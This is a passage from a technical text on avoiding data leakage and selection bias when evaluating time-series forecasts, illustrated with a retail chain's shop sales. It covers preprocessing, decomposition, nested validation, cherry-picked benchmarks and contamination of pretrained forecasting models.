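Some models give the same forecasts whatever numbers the program scales with. Take a model for a single shop, $y_{t+1} = a + b\,y_t$, which the program fits by least squares after subtracting some number $m$ and dividing by some number $s$. In scaled units the model is $z_{t+1} = \alpha + \beta z_t$, and converting it back gives

$$y_{t+1} = \underbrace{(1-\beta)\,m + s\,\alpha}_{a} + \underbrace{\beta}_{b}\,y_t$$

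Every line in scaled units therefore matches exactly one line in sales units, with its squared errors divided by the constant $s^2$. The same line fits best in both units, so $m$ and $s$ have no effect on the forecasts, even if they are computed from the test period. In the example, the full sample has a mean of 106 and a standard deviation of 12, so the training values scale to −0.5. A least-squares model with only an intercept learns −0.5, converts it back to $106 - 6 = 100$, and has the correct error of 30.

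A pooled model, which has one $\alpha$ and one $\beta$ for all 400 shops, loses this protection when each shop has its own $m_i$ and $s_i$. Shop $i$ then has the intercept $(1-\beta)m_i + s_i\alpha$, and the common $\alpha$ can absorb a shift that affects all shops alike but not one that affects a single shop. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, $\alpha$ is close to zero, and one shop's mean is 106 instead of 100 because it includes the test period, when the shop's sales jumped. The shop's forecasts then rise by 3 towards the new level. A cluster model has the same weakness because the shops in a cluster also share $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

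Regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients, removes the protection even for a single shop. Ridge regression adds $\lambda\beta^2$ to the sum of squared errors. If the program does this in scaled units, it minimises the following in sales units:

$$\sum_t (y_{t+1} - a - b\,y_t)^2 + \lambda s^2 b^2$$

The scale now sets the strength of the penalty. If the example also has week-to-week noise with a standard deviation of 5, the standard deviation is 5 in the training period and 13 in the full sample. Using the leaked full-sample value therefore makes the penalty nearly seven times stronger. If the penalty also covers the intercept, it pulls the forecasts towards $m$ as well, and a leaked $m$ is closer to the test data.

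A wrong penalty can just as easily make the forecasts worse. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, studied the Lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients. They rescaled the inputs using variances computed from the training and validation data together. With five inputs, the validation error was higher than the true error, and they prove that this is always the case for a simplified Lasso on noise-free data. The pattern did not hold with 10,000 inputs.

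Neural networks also react to the scale. Training starts from small random weights and moves them in steps of limited size, often stopping before the fit is complete, so the same data in different units can lead to a different network. In the experiments of *Be Wary of Your Time Series Preprocessing* (2026), the forecast errors of Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, depended noticeably on the scaling method. (Choosing among methods is a job for validation data.)

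### Errors in scaled units

Many papers report errors in scaled units, so the reported error depends on the scale even when the forecasts stay the same. In the noisy version of the example, a forecast of 100 for a value of 130 has an error of 30, which is 6 training standard deviations but only 2.3 full-sample standard deviations. Using the leaked scale cuts the reported error by more than 60%.

Comparisons between models remain valid despite this if all errors are divided by the same constant. *Learning the Context of Errors* (2026) computes errors in the original units, then divides those of both the original and the improved model by one constant per dataset, which does not change the percentage improvement.

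When each shop's sales are divided by their own standard deviation, that divisor also determines how much the shop's errors count in the average. A standard deviation computed with test data shrinks the errors of the shops whose sales changed most in the test period. A model that handles changes badly could then score better than one that handles them well. The chain can avoid this by converting forecasts back to sales before calculating errors, or by dividing by training standard deviations.

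### Gaps and outliers

Suppose a shop's sales figure for week 135 is missing. For a forecast made at the end of that week, the program can fill the gap with the training median or the sales from week 134, but it cannot interpolate between weeks 134 and 136 because week 136 is still in the future. Week 135 is also a target for earlier forecasts. The analyst should leave it out when scoring them, since a filled-in target would only measure how closely the forecast matches the imputed value.

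Interpolation inside the training period can leak target values into training inputs. Suppose week 60 is missing and the program fills it with the average of weeks 59 and 61. This uses no future data at week 104, because all three weeks are over by then. But in the training window with its origin at week 60, half of the filled input comes from week 61, the first week of the target. The model learns to give its latest input slightly too much weight. The test score is still valid, but the model it measures is slightly worse. Filling gaps only from earlier weeks avoids the problem.

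In Sharma's experiments, filling gaps with column medians computed from the full data hardly mattered, because a random split leaves the training and full-data medians nearly equal. The two medians can differ in a series whose level changes, although the median is less sensitive to such changes than the mean. In the 100-to-130 example, the median is 100 in both the training period and the full sample.

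Computing outlier limits without leakage can make forecasts less accurate. A common rule clips values more than three standard deviations from the mean. In the example, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, so the training limits are 85 and 115, and the program clips the new level of 130 to 115. Full-sample limits are 67 and 145, which leave the new level unchanged. The leaky pipeline forecasts better, but nobody could have run it at the time because its limits use future data. The clean test correctly shows that fixed limits fail when the level moves. If validation data reveal the same weakness, the pipeline can recalculate the limits at each forecast origin from recent data, such as the latest 26 weeks.

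The program should never clip test targets. Cutting 130 down to 115 would halve the error of a forecast of 100.

### Preprocessing that ignores the target

Outside forecasting, many statisticians have considered it safe to preprocess the inputs before splitting the data. Moscovich and Rosset quote *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook, which allows an analyst to pick the 1,000 inputs with the highest variance before cross-validation because this step does not use the target. They also found that seven of 20 papers with cross-validated predictions published in *Science* over a year and a half had preprocessed the whole dataset before splitting it.

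They show that this can bias the validation error in either direction. In one of their examples, which concerns rare categories, an analyst predicts the effect of a promotion from its type. There are $C$ equally common types, whose true effects have mean zero and variance 1, and each observation adds noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The analyst has $n$ training cases and one held-out case. Types with fewer than two cases go into a "rare" group, for which the analyst predicts zero. For every other type, the analyst predicts the average of its training cases.

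The mistake is to count the held-out case when deciding which types are rare. This matters for types with exactly one training case. If the held-out case is of such a type, it raises the count to two and the type stays out of the rare group. The prediction is then the single training value, whose noise adds $\sigma^2$ to the expected squared error. A new case of a type with one training case usually gets a prediction of zero instead, because the type has gone into the rare group, and this adds 1 on average. Everywhere else the held-out case and a new case have the same expected error. Multiplying the difference by its probability gives the bias of the validation error:

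$$\text{bias} = (\sigma^2 - 1)\,\frac{n}{C}\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)^{n}$$

For $\sigma = 0$, this is the formula Moscovich and Rosset derive. With 20 types and 20 training cases, the validation error without noise is 0.36, half the true error of 0.72. With $\sigma = 1.5$, the bias changes sign, and the validation error is 3.72 against a true error of 3.28. This is because a single noisy value is a worse prediction than zero, and the held-out case gets the noisy value more often than a new case would. In a simulation that required four cases per type, Moscovich and Rosset found that the sign of the bias also depended on the size of the validation set.

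A pessimistic bias can lead an analyst to discard a useful model. When they selected the inputs with the highest variance, extreme values in the validation data affected which inputs were chosen, and those same values were hard to predict from. In one setting with 100 inputs and 20 to 25 training cases, the model's validation error was higher than the error of always predicting zero, although its true error was lower. In all three of their cases, the bias disappears as the training data grow and everything else stays the same.

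Hornung and colleagues measured the effect on real data, predicting a patient group from the activity of thousands of genes. They compared the cross-validation error after preparing the whole dataset at once, $e_{\text{incomplete}}$, with the error after repeating the preparation in each fold, $e_{\text{full}}$. Their measure is

$$1 - \frac{e_{\text{incomplete}}}{e_{\text{full}}}$$

A value of 0.1 means that the shortcut makes the error look 10% lower. For two forms of normalisation on 12 datasets, the overall value was never above 0.0064. Principal component analysis, which replaces thousands of columns with a few weighted combinations that preserve as much of the variation as possible, gave values of 0 to 0.11 on 20 other datasets. For comparison, selecting genes by their relation to the target gave values of 0.27 to 0.61.

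Hornung and colleagues conclude that these forms of normalisation can safely be done before the split but principal component analysis cannot. However, they set their measure to zero whenever preprocessing before the split gives the higher error, so it cannot detect the pessimistic bias that Moscovich and Rosset describe. Their figures for principal component analysis also depend on a few datasets. In one setting, leaving out three of the 20 reduced the measure from 0.09 to below 0.01.

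Normalisation leaks badly when the shift it removes is related to the target. *Model validation in machine learning* constructs such a case, with small batches of data that differ strongly in level and in how common each class is. Standardising all the data at once gave an accuracy of 88.3% (28 errors), while standardising within each fold gave 82.5% (42 errors). Sales series are closer to this case than to the gene data, because a change in a shop's level is part of what the chain wants to forecast.

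### Smoothing

A leaked mean passes one number per series to the model. Smoothing can pass it the actual test values. Suppose the program replaces each week's sales with a centred five-week average:

$$s_t = \tfrac{1}{5}\,(y_{t-2}+y_{t-1}+y_t+y_{t+1}+y_{t+2})$$

If it smooths the whole series and adds the result to the inputs, a forecaster at the end of week 130 has $s_{129}$, which contains week 131. Since it also has the raw sales of weeks 127 to 130, simple subtraction yields the answer:

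$$y_{131} = 5\,s_{129} - y_{127} - y_{128} - y_{129} - y_{130}$$

The same calculation with $s_{130}$ then gives week 132. A linear model can learn these formulas from the training windows and forecast two weeks ahead without error. Splitting the data by date afterwards does not remove the leak, because an input with an earlier date already contains the future sales.

An average over the current week and the four before it avoids this problem but reacts to changes about two weeks later than the centred one. The analyst must also measure errors against the raw sales, because a smoothed target is easier to predict.

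### Decomposition

A decomposition splits a series into parts that should be easier to forecast separately. The simplest version estimates a seasonal pattern, such as the ratio of sales in Christmas week to sales in an average week. The chain's training period contains two Christmases, and its test period contains one. If the ratio was 2 for both training Christmases and 2.4 for the test Christmas, a pattern estimated from all three gives 2.13. Including the test period closes a third of the gap between the training estimate and the test value, although the test period makes up only a sixth of the data.

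Other methods split a series by frequency, from fast fluctuations to slow drifts. Hewamalage and colleagues tested one of them, empirical mode decomposition (EMD), on an artificial random walk, a series in which every change is random. The best possible forecast for such a series, without leakage, is the last known value. They forecast 20 steps ahead from 50 origins, modelling each EMD component separately. Repeating the last value gave a root mean squared error of 3.46. Decomposing only the data before each origin gave 5.65, and decomposing the whole series first gave 3.12. The leak therefore cut the error by 45%, to below that of repeating the last value, although the difference from repeating the last value was not quite statistically significant.

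The effect can be far larger on real data. Jiang, Wu and Chen (2024), in *Revisiting the Efficacy of Signal Decomposition in AI-based Time Series Prediction*, used six series of weather, ocean and solar measurements. An LSTM network received the last twelve values and had to predict the next one, with or without extra inputs from a decomposition. They trained on the first 75% of each series and tested on the rest. Besides EMD they tried a wavelet transform, which separates a smooth part from the detail, and singular spectrum analysis, which extracts recurring patterns with matrix algebra. The table gives the mean squared test errors for two of the series:

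| Extra inputs | Wind speed, whole series decomposed | Wind speed, past only | Solar radiation, whole series decomposed | Solar radiation, past only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMD | 0.326 | 1.979 | 0.420 | 1.206 |
| Wavelets | 0.131 | 1.800 | 0.103 | 1.300 |
| Singular spectrum | 0.004 | 1.825 | 0.007 | 1.385 |

Without extra inputs, the network's error was 1.543 for wind speed and 1.097 for solar radiation, so leaky singular spectrum analysis removed more than 99% of the error in both series. With clean decomposition, the network did worse than with no decomposition, and for wind speed it also did worse than repeating the last value, which had an error of 1.663.

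Jiang and colleagues traced most of the leak in EMD to the fastest component, while Hewamalage and colleagues point to the slow ones. Their different forecast horizons probably explain this, because the next value depends on fine detail, whereas a value 20 steps ahead depends more on where the series is drifting.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that decomposition hardly helps forecasting, but their clean version may have put decomposition at a disadvantage. As they describe it, the program decomposes the training period in one piece but decomposes the test data afresh at every step. The training inputs then contain information about later training values, so the network learns to rely on information about later values that it won't have in testing. The same happens with the interpolated gap, but here every training input is affected.

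Feng, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *VMDNet*, raise this objection to studies that split first and decompose afterwards. They decompose each input window separately in both training and testing, so that both have the same limits. On Polish electricity demand, with an input and a horizon of 336 hours each, their network had an error of 0.231 with decomposition and 0.249 without. The gain depended on the network's design, since the error rose to 0.274 when one decoder, instead of several, handled all the components. So decomposition without leakage can help a little, at least on strongly periodic data, but far less than the 99% above.

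The drawback of decomposing at each origin is that the components are least reliable at the end of the data, where the forecast starts, because the calculation has no later values to use there. *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021) lists several remedies. One is to extend the series with a few forecasts from a simple model before decomposing it, which does not leak future data because the forecasts come from past data. The paper itself decomposes a longer stretch of past data and uses only part of the resulting components as inputs.

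Nikseresht (2025), in *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning*, proves that a wavelet method of this family leaks future information when it runs on the full sample, and therefore restricts each decomposition to data up to the forecast origin. The extra computing time is often manageable. Feng and colleagues needed 1.7 milliseconds per window on their hardware. At that speed, the chain could decompose all 46,000 windows of its final training set in about 80 seconds.

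### Extracted features

Programs such as tsfeatures and catch22 summarise a series in a few numbers, for example the strength of its trend or how closely each value follows the one before. A pooled model can use them to distinguish different kinds of shop. Because the numbers change over time, Hewamalage and colleagues advise calculating them from training data only, or recalculating them for each input window. A trend calculated over all 156 weeks would give the model information about which shops grow in the test period. The same restriction applies when the chain uses these numbers to cluster shops.

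Features calculated from a fixed training period can still cause a milder problem within that period. For a training window ending at week 40, a trend calculated over weeks 1 to 104 includes information from the following 64 weeks. In the test, the feature contains only past information, so the model may give it too much weight. Recalculating the trend from each window's inputs removes this mismatch, but a twelve-week window may be too short for a reliable estimate.

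### Statistics inside validation folds

If the chain validates its options from several origins, say weeks 52, 78 and 104, it needs separate statistics for each. A model that forecasts from week 52 should use means, limits and fill values calculated only from weeks 1 to 52. Calculating them once on all the training data would leak information from later weeks into the validation forecasts, even though the test period remains untouched.

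An early version of 4Cast Lab, a free forecasting program, chose its models by cross-validation in time order within the training period (Gogas, 2026, *4Cast Lab*). It repeated the scaling in every fold, but in the manual workflow it calculated the fill values and outlier limits once on all training rows. It also selected the input variables once and used them in every fold. The data in each validation fold therefore influenced the models being tested on it. After a reviewer objected, Gogas changed the program to recalculate the fill values and outlier limits and reselect the input variables within each fold.

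Gogas measured how much the correction changed the validation scores on artificial data. For gap filling and clipping, the change was 0.03 or less. For variable selection, Gogas used 80 rows and 120 predictors of pure noise, so no model could do better than an AUC of 0.5. Selecting variables once on all rows gave an AUC of 0.77, and selecting them within each fold gave 0.42.

The difference is so large because variable selection uses the target. Among 120 random columns, a few will correlate with the outcome by chance over all 80 rows. Because those rows include the validation rows, the correlation holds there too and looks like forecasting skill. Repeating the selection in each fold also finds chance correlations, but they don't extend beyond the fitting rows. If the chain considers 120 candidate inputs, such as old sales, weather and local events, it should repeat their selection at every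 validation origin, even if it has to save computation on the other steps.

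## Choosing models and hyperparameters

Selection bias usually makes the chain's best validation error too low, even when every preprocessing statistic comes from the right weeks. We can calculate this bias for a simple case.

### Why the lowest error is too low

Suppose the chain compares $M$ options that are all equally good, with a true error of $\mu$. It measures each one with some noise:

$$e_k = \mu + s Z_k$$

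Here $Z_k$ is a standard normal variable, independent for each option, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the measurement error. The option with the lowest $Z_k$ wins. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the expected minimum of $M$ such variables is minus their expected maximum, which we can call $c(M)$:

$$E[\min_k e_k] = \mu - s\,c(M)$$

For two options, $c$ has a simple form. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. The average of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ is zero in expectation, and the expected distance is $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, so $c(2) = 1/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.56$. For more options a computer finds $c$ by numerical integration. The last two columns show the winner's expected score when the true error of every option is 1.00:

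| Options $M$ | $c(M)$ | Score if $s = 0.01$ | Score if $s = 0.03$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.994 | 0.983 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.988 | 0.965 |
| 7 | 1.35 | 0.986 | 0.959 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.981 | 0.944 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.968 | 0.903 |

If 20 options are equally good and $s = 0.03$, the winner seems 5.6% better than it is. Noise affects this bias more than the number of options does. Tripling $s$ triples the bias, while going from 20 options to 1,000 raises it by about 74%.

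In practice the measurement errors are not independent, because all options forecast the same weeks and a difficult week raises all their errors. If every pair of measurement errors has the same correlation $\rho$, each one consists of a shared part $W$ and a part of its own:

$$e_k = \mu + s\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_k\right)$$

The shared part moves all options up or down together, so it has no influence on which one wins, and its expected value is zero. Only the individual parts contribute to the bias:

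$$E[\min_k e_k] = \mu - s\sqrt{1-\rho}\;c(M)$$

A correlation of 0.9 reduces the bias to about a third, so the winner of 20 options with $s = 0.03$ scores 0.982 instead of 0.944. The chain gets this benefit only if it measures every option on the same shops and weeks.

Real options differ in quality, so luck can also lead to choosing a worse one. Suppose two options have true errors of 1.00 and 1.02, and $s$ is 0.03. If their measurement errors are independent, the worse option is chosen 32% of the time. The true error of the chosen option then averages 1.006, while its measured error averages 0.991. If the measurement errors have a correlation of 0.9, the worse option is chosen only 7% of the time.

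### How far a search can overfit

The more freedom a search has, the more it can fit noise in the validation data. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of one classifier on 13 benchmark data sets, most of them split into training and test cases in 100 different ways. The simple version has two hyperparameters, one for regularisation and one for how quickly the similarity between two cases falls with distance. The flexible version has a separate distance setting for each input variable. Making all these settings equal reproduces the simple version, so with the ideal settings the flexible version could never do worse.

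When settings were chosen by leave-one-out error, the more flexible version of the model reached a lower leave-one-out error than the simpler one on 11 of the 13 data sets, but its test error was higher on eight of those 11. The worst case was a data set with 170 training cases and 13 inputs, where going from two hyperparameters to 14 reduced the selection criterion from 42.6 to 37.0 but raised the test error from 16.7% to 22.8%.

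A small validation set can also make the choice of hyperparameters unreliable. Cawley and Talbot kept the same training set of 256 artificial cases and chose the two hyperparameters of the simple version 100 times, each time with a different validation set of 64 cases. The chosen models ranged from much too simple to badly overfitted. With validation sets of 256 cases, the choices were much closer to the best values.

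Cawley and Talbot also measured how much selection distorts the reported error. A common shortcut is to tune the hyperparameters once on all the data and then run cross-validation with those settings. On all 13 data sets, this gave an error 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points lower than repeating the tuning inside every fold, even with only two hyperparameters to tune. A bias of this size could decide a comparison between classifiers, because three different classifiers showed no significant difference when they were tuned properly.

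Another shortcut is to tune on the first five splits and use the median settings for all 100. This lowered the measured error by up to 1.01 points. Some of that reduction could come from test cases that had been used in tuning, but the shortcut also gave lower errors on artificial data where no case appeared twice. The median of five searches varies less than the result of one, so the shortcut evaluates a better procedure than a user with a single data set can run. The benefit also differed between classifiers. On the data set with the 1.01-point reduction, a rival classifier's error fell by only 0.27 points.

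These are small classification problems with independent cases, so the percentages don't apply to the shops. The same mechanism still affects the shops, because their 10,400 validation figures come from a single half-year and contain much less information than 10,400 independent figures would.

### A separate validation period

The simplest protection is to choose the model on the validation period and report its test score instead of its validation error, as the chain does in the running example.

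The comparison holds out the 26 most recent weeks of training data for validation. If a chain has three years of history, two years remain for training after the 26-week validation and test periods, which is enough. If it has only two years, one year remains, and a model trained on only one year cannot distinguish a seasonal peak from a one-off. Halving the validation period to 13 weeks frees some data for training but makes the measurement noisier. If the errors of different weeks are independent, $s$ rises by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, from 0.03 to 0.042.

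A validation period from January to June also contains no Christmas, so an option that handles December badly can win.

### Several validation origins

The chain can reduce the noise by validating more than once. It fits every option on weeks 1 to 52 and measures the error on weeks 53 to 78. It then repeats this with the training data ending at week 78 and at week 104, and averages the three errors for each option. If the three measurements are independent, $s$ falls by a factor of $\sqrt 3$, from 0.03 to 0.017, and the bias for 20 options falls from 0.056 to 0.032. The second validation period, weeks 79 to 104, includes Christmas.

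Each option now needs three fits instead of one, and the earliest fit has little training data. Its 52 weeks yield 37 training windows per shop, compared with 89 from 104 weeks. Options that need a long history will perform worse here than they would after the refit on 130 weeks, so the average favours simple models. Starting at week 78 reduces this problem but removes a third of the measurements.

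Testing at several forecast origins helps most when there are few series to average over. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, uses up to 20 origins for data sets with fewer than 10 series, up to 10 for those with 10 to 2,000 series, and one for larger data sets. A single origin is risky even with thousands of series if they share the same shocks, as shops in one country do.

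### Nested validation

Several validation origins give a better choice, but the winner's average error is still the lowest of many. Nested validation removes the bias from the reported error by repeating the whole search inside each of several outer splits, and testing each winner on data that its search did not use. The chain could set it up like this:

| Fit all options | Choose the best | Refit it | Test it |
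|---|---|---|---|
| 1–52 | 53–78 | 1–78 | 79–104 |
| 1–78 | 79–104 | 1–104 | 105–130 |
| 1–104 | 105–130 | 1–130 | 131–156 |

The bottom row is the running example. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) points out that the ordinary division into training, validation and test data is nested validation with a single outer split. The extra rows test the procedure in two more half-years, so the average score depends less on one unusual autumn.

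The three searches may each choose a different option. This is not a problem because the average score, like a single test score, measures the performance of the whole procedure.

Weeks 105 to 130 are test data in the middle row and validation data in the bottom row. This is legitimate because the bottom row simulates a choice made at the end of week 130, when those figures are available. But if an analyst adds a new option to the list after seeing the first two test scores, those scores are no longer reliable estimates of performance on unseen data. The bottom row's test score is still reliable, provided that nobody has looked at weeks 131 to 156.

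With 20 options, the chain needs 63 fits instead of 21. Sauer and colleagues reduce the computation by using ten folds for the outer test but only two for the inner search. They argue that the inner search only has to find a good option, not estimate its error precisely.

An analyst who searched for settings by hand can hardly use nested validation, because it requires repeating the same search several times from scratch. Sauer and colleagues note that the analyst may not even remember which settings the search included.

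With two years of history, a second outer split would have to fit its options on 26 weeks, which is too short to show yearly patterns. The chain therefore has only one outer split and a rough score, but it can still reduce the bias by comparing fewer options. Choosing among three options fixed in advance has an expected bias of $0.85s$, less than half the $1.87s$ for 20. Cawley and Talbot also suggest stopping the search early, penalising extreme settings, or averaging over several settings.

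### What counts as a hyperparameter

The $M$ in the formula counts every version of the pipeline that the analyst tried and compared, including those the analyst didn't think of as tuning. Sauer and colleagues argue that whenever a preprocessing step allows more than one option, the choice is a hyperparameter, and so is the decision to use the step at all. Trying a different way to fill gaps because the last result was disappointing is therefore tuning, even if the final program contains no trace of it. Three scaling methods, two ways to fill gaps, four input lengths and five random seeds combine to make 120 pipelines.

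Sauer and colleagues tested how such informal tuning affects reported results. They used decision trees to predict the average daily cost of care from 1,449 records of palliative home care in Germany. In each of 50 repetitions, they split the records randomly into two halves, developed a model on one half, and compared the performance they would have reported with its performance on the other half. Five preprocessing steps had two or four options each. One procedure imitated an inexperienced user by trying 16 combinations step by step and keeping whatever fit the training data best.

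In the worst setting, with 362 training records, this procedure overstated $R^2$, the share of the variation that a model explains, by a median of 0.253 across repetitions. Leaving all options at their defaults overstated it by 0.184. Most of the error therefore came from scoring the model on its own training data, and the informal search added about 0.07. When a program chose the settings by cross-validation, even the score on the training data was at most 0.035 too high.

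All of the models predicted new data poorly, with a best median $R^2$ of 0.074. Yet informal tuning produced apparent $R^2$ values of 0.176 and 0.234 at the two sample sizes. These are close to the 0.17 and 0.27 reported for Australian and British models that practitioners considered usable.

The remedy for the preprocessing chain is to search its options together with the model settings and choose among them on validation data. That search should also include the number of clusters, although choosing this number raises problems of its own.

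**Random seeds.** A neural network starts from random weights, so two runs with the same settings produce different forecasts. If an analyst runs a new network with ten seeds, keeps the best, and compares it with one run of an equally good rival, the new network's measured error will be lower by $1.54s$ on average, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the error between runs and the errors are normally distributed. Reusing the winning seed when refitting doesn't preserve the advantage, because the same seed with 26 more weeks of data produces a different network. It is better to compare the average error over several seeds, or to average the forecasts of several runs and treat the result as one option.

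**Early stopping.** Many programs measure a network's validation error after each epoch (one pass through the training data) and keep the version with the lowest error. A network trained for 100 epochs is thus judged by the lowest of 100 validation errors, while exponential smoothing has only one. This biases the comparison in the network's favour, though less than choosing among 100 independent models would, because successive versions of a network are similar. The chain can avoid this bias by using the last weeks of the training period, say weeks 93 to 104, to choose the epoch, and weeks 105 to 130 to compare models. It must then decide how many epochs to use in the refit. Using the test period to choose the epoch leaks test data directly.

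**Input length.** Longer inputs leave fewer training windows. Each shop has 89 windows with twelve weeks of input, but 49 with 52 weeks. If a comparison trains on weeks 1 to 52, it cannot include the 52-week option, because no window fits. All options should forecast from the same 23 validation origins. If a program takes inputs only from validation weeks, its first origin is week 112 with eight weeks of input and week 116 with twelve. The options are then tested on different weeks, so the chance effects of particular weeks no longer cancel out in the comparison.

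### Choosing which results to report

Selection can also happen after all the models have run. The chain's analyst could report only the one-week horizon, only the city shops, or whichever error measure makes the new system look best. Researchers who publish a forecasting method can similarly choose which data sets to report.

Roque, Cerqueira and colleagues (2025), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, compared forecasting methods on a varied collection of benchmark data sets and measured how the ranking would change if a study reported only some of them. Most studies they found used four data sets. Depending on which four were reported, 46% of the methods could rank first and 77% could rank in the top three. Using six data sets instead of three reduced the risk of identifying the wrong method as best by about 40%. Recent deep-learning methods were more sensitive to the choice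 of data sets than classical ones.

The 46% measures what selective reporting could achieve, not how often researchers do it. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* also counts a random choice of a few unrepresentative data sets as cherry-picking. That definition seems too broad, because a random choice makes the ranking noisy without favouring any particular method, while a choice made after seeing the results favours the author's own method. However, readers can't tell which kind of choice was made.

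*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) makes the same point with a deliberately useless method, which classifies a time series by its distance from known examples after deleting the first quarter of every series. It beat the standard method on all 20 hand-picked data sets, but the results on the whole archive confirmed that it was a bad idea.

Fixing the data sets, horizons and error measures before seeing any results, and reporting all of them, helps prevent researchers from selecting those that favour a particular model. Shchur and colleagues also estimate how much a ranking depends on the tasks in the benchmark. They draw 100 tasks with replacement from their 100, repeat this 1,000 times, and recalculate the comparison between each pair of models each time. The first-place model was clearly ahead, but the difference between second and third was too uncertain to rank them reliably.

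### Pretrained forecasters

The chain might add a time series foundation model, such as Chronos or TimesFM, to its candidates. These models have learnt from a large collection of series and can forecast new ones without being fitted to them. The test period may already have influenced the model's weights, and the chain cannot find this leak in its own program. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* calls this parametric leakage, as opposed to feature leakage, where the inputs contain later information.

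*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes direct leakage, where the pretraining data included the test series itself, from indirect leakage, where it included a closely related series. A private company's sales are unlikely to be in a public collection, but another retailer's sales for the same autumn could be, and they would reflect the same heatwave or price war.

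Under the working rule, the chain can use a published model only if its weights existed at the forecast origin. A model published before the end of week 130 cannot have been trained on the test period. But if it came out in week 120, it may have been trained on weeks 105 to 119, which are validation weeks for the other candidates. Its validation error could then be too low, and the chain might choose it over a better model. The test would still measure the chosen model's error correctly. A fair comparison needs a version from week 104 or earlier, which may rule out the newest models.

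Public benchmarks can't apply this rule, because their data are often older than any of the models. Shchur and colleagues instead require anyone who submits a model to fev-bench to state, for each task, whether the model trained on any part of that data set. Where it did, the organisers replace its results with the scores of Chronos-Bolt, an older pretrained model that was not trained on any of the benchmark's data. Dropping those tasks for one model would mean comparing models on different tasks, and dropping them for every model would shrink the benchmark with each new submission.

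The reported overlap ranges from none of the tasks for Chronos-2 and 1% for TiRex to 10% for TimesFM-2.5 and 28% for Moirai-2.0. When Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai-2.0 and dropped the ten tasks that overlapped for any other model, the ranking stayed the same. The replacement matters more for Moirai-2.0. It finished almost level with Chronos-Bolt, but more than a quarter of the results counted for it were Chronos-Bolt's. The rule also ignores overlap at a different frequency, so a model trained on hourly data can be treated as if it had not seen the daily totals of the same data. Nobody checks the declarations independently, although the benchmark's team includes developers of Chronos-2, which ranks first.

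### Measuring and detecting pretraining leaks

It is hard to measure how much a pretrained model gains from having seen the test data. Comparing its accuracy on old and new data is unreliable, because the new data may be easier or harder to forecast. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found that American rainfall after June 2024 was easier to forecast than rainfall from 2010 to 2014, even at gauges whose readings from both periods were absent from the model's pretraining data.

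Yang and colleagues therefore compared gauges within the same years. Chronos was pretrained on daily records from some gauges in a national network but not from their neighbours. The researchers took 299 windows, each with 512 days of input and 64 days to forecast, and matched them value by value with the published training files. They then compared the model's loss on these windows with its loss on 300 windows from neighbouring gauges.

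The windows that Chronos had seen were slightly harder to forecast, both for Chronos and for five other pretrained models that, as far as their documentation shows, had seen neither these windows nor the comparison windows. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues estimated that any advantage from leakage was below about 5 to 6% of the loss. The study could reliably have detected only an advantage of 11.5% or more, so the 5 to 6% bound depends on the observed difference having been in the opposite direction to a leakage advantage.

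To find out why the effect was so small, they planted copies of rainfall windows in a new training set and continued training six models on it. Exact copies became detectable after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model, but Moirai showed no effect even after 320. They estimated that Chronos had seen each day of the gauge records only about once in unmixed form during pretraining. TimesFM also responded to near-copies and mixtures of series, so indirect leakage is a more serious concern for that model.

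A limit of 5% for one variable and one family of models does not show that leakage is harmless in general. On fev-bench, the errors of the second- and third-place models differ by less than 1%. The two studies use different error measures, but an advantage of even 2% could plausibly change such a ranking. Effects were larger in other experiments, including one cited by Yang and colleagues in which adding related series from the same period to the training data of a small network changed its error by about 12% on average.

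Methods for detecting whether a model has already seen a series work poorly so far. Four scores based on the model's loss could not separate rainfall windows it had seen from those it had not, although they could detect heavily repeated copies. A low loss is weak evidence that the model has seen a series, because a smooth seasonal series is easy to forecast even for a model that has never seen it.

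Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, check whether a data set was in a model's training data. They train the model briefly on the data set and record how far the loss falls relative to how far the weights move. If the model was already trained on the data, its loss should fall quickly with small changes to the weights. Easy data produce the same pattern, so they compare the result with reference models that have never been trained on other time series. They tested six pretrained models on 137 data sets, using the developers' documentation to decide which data sets had leaked. The best version of the test reached a balanced accuracy of 0.603, compared with 0.528 for the loss alone and 0.5 for guessing.

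On 50 data sets collected after the models' release, the method correctly cleared 97.3% of the cases. A method that never raised an alarm would clear 100%, so this figure doesn't show that the method can detect leaks. If it cleared clean data at the same rate in the main experiment, its balanced accuracy of 0.603 would mean that it caught only about a quarter of the leaks. The chain could treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, but could not treat the absence of one as evidence that a model is clean.

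### Withheld data and registered forecasts

Two evaluation designs remove the need to trust the developers' disclosures. In the first, the organisers keep the test values secret and score the forecasts that others submit. In the second, forecasters register their forecasts before the outcome exists, and the forecasts are scored once it is known.

Testing on withheld data gives a result immediately, but the values already exist and can leak. In the M4 competition, some of them appeared in other series. Repeated submissions also bring back selection bias. A team that submits 20 equally good versions and keeps the best can expect a score that is too low by $1.87s$, or less if the versions are similar, so organisers have to limit the number of attempts. Shchur and colleagues add that developers don't see the errors on individual series, so they can't see where their model fails.

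A forecast registered before the outcome occurs cannot have used that outcome, directly or through a related series, whatever data the model was trained on. However, Shchur and colleagues expect waits of months for results, which makes the method impractical for developing models. The results also cover only one recent period, which may have been unusual. A team can still register 20 forecasts and publicise only the best, unless the register shows all of them.

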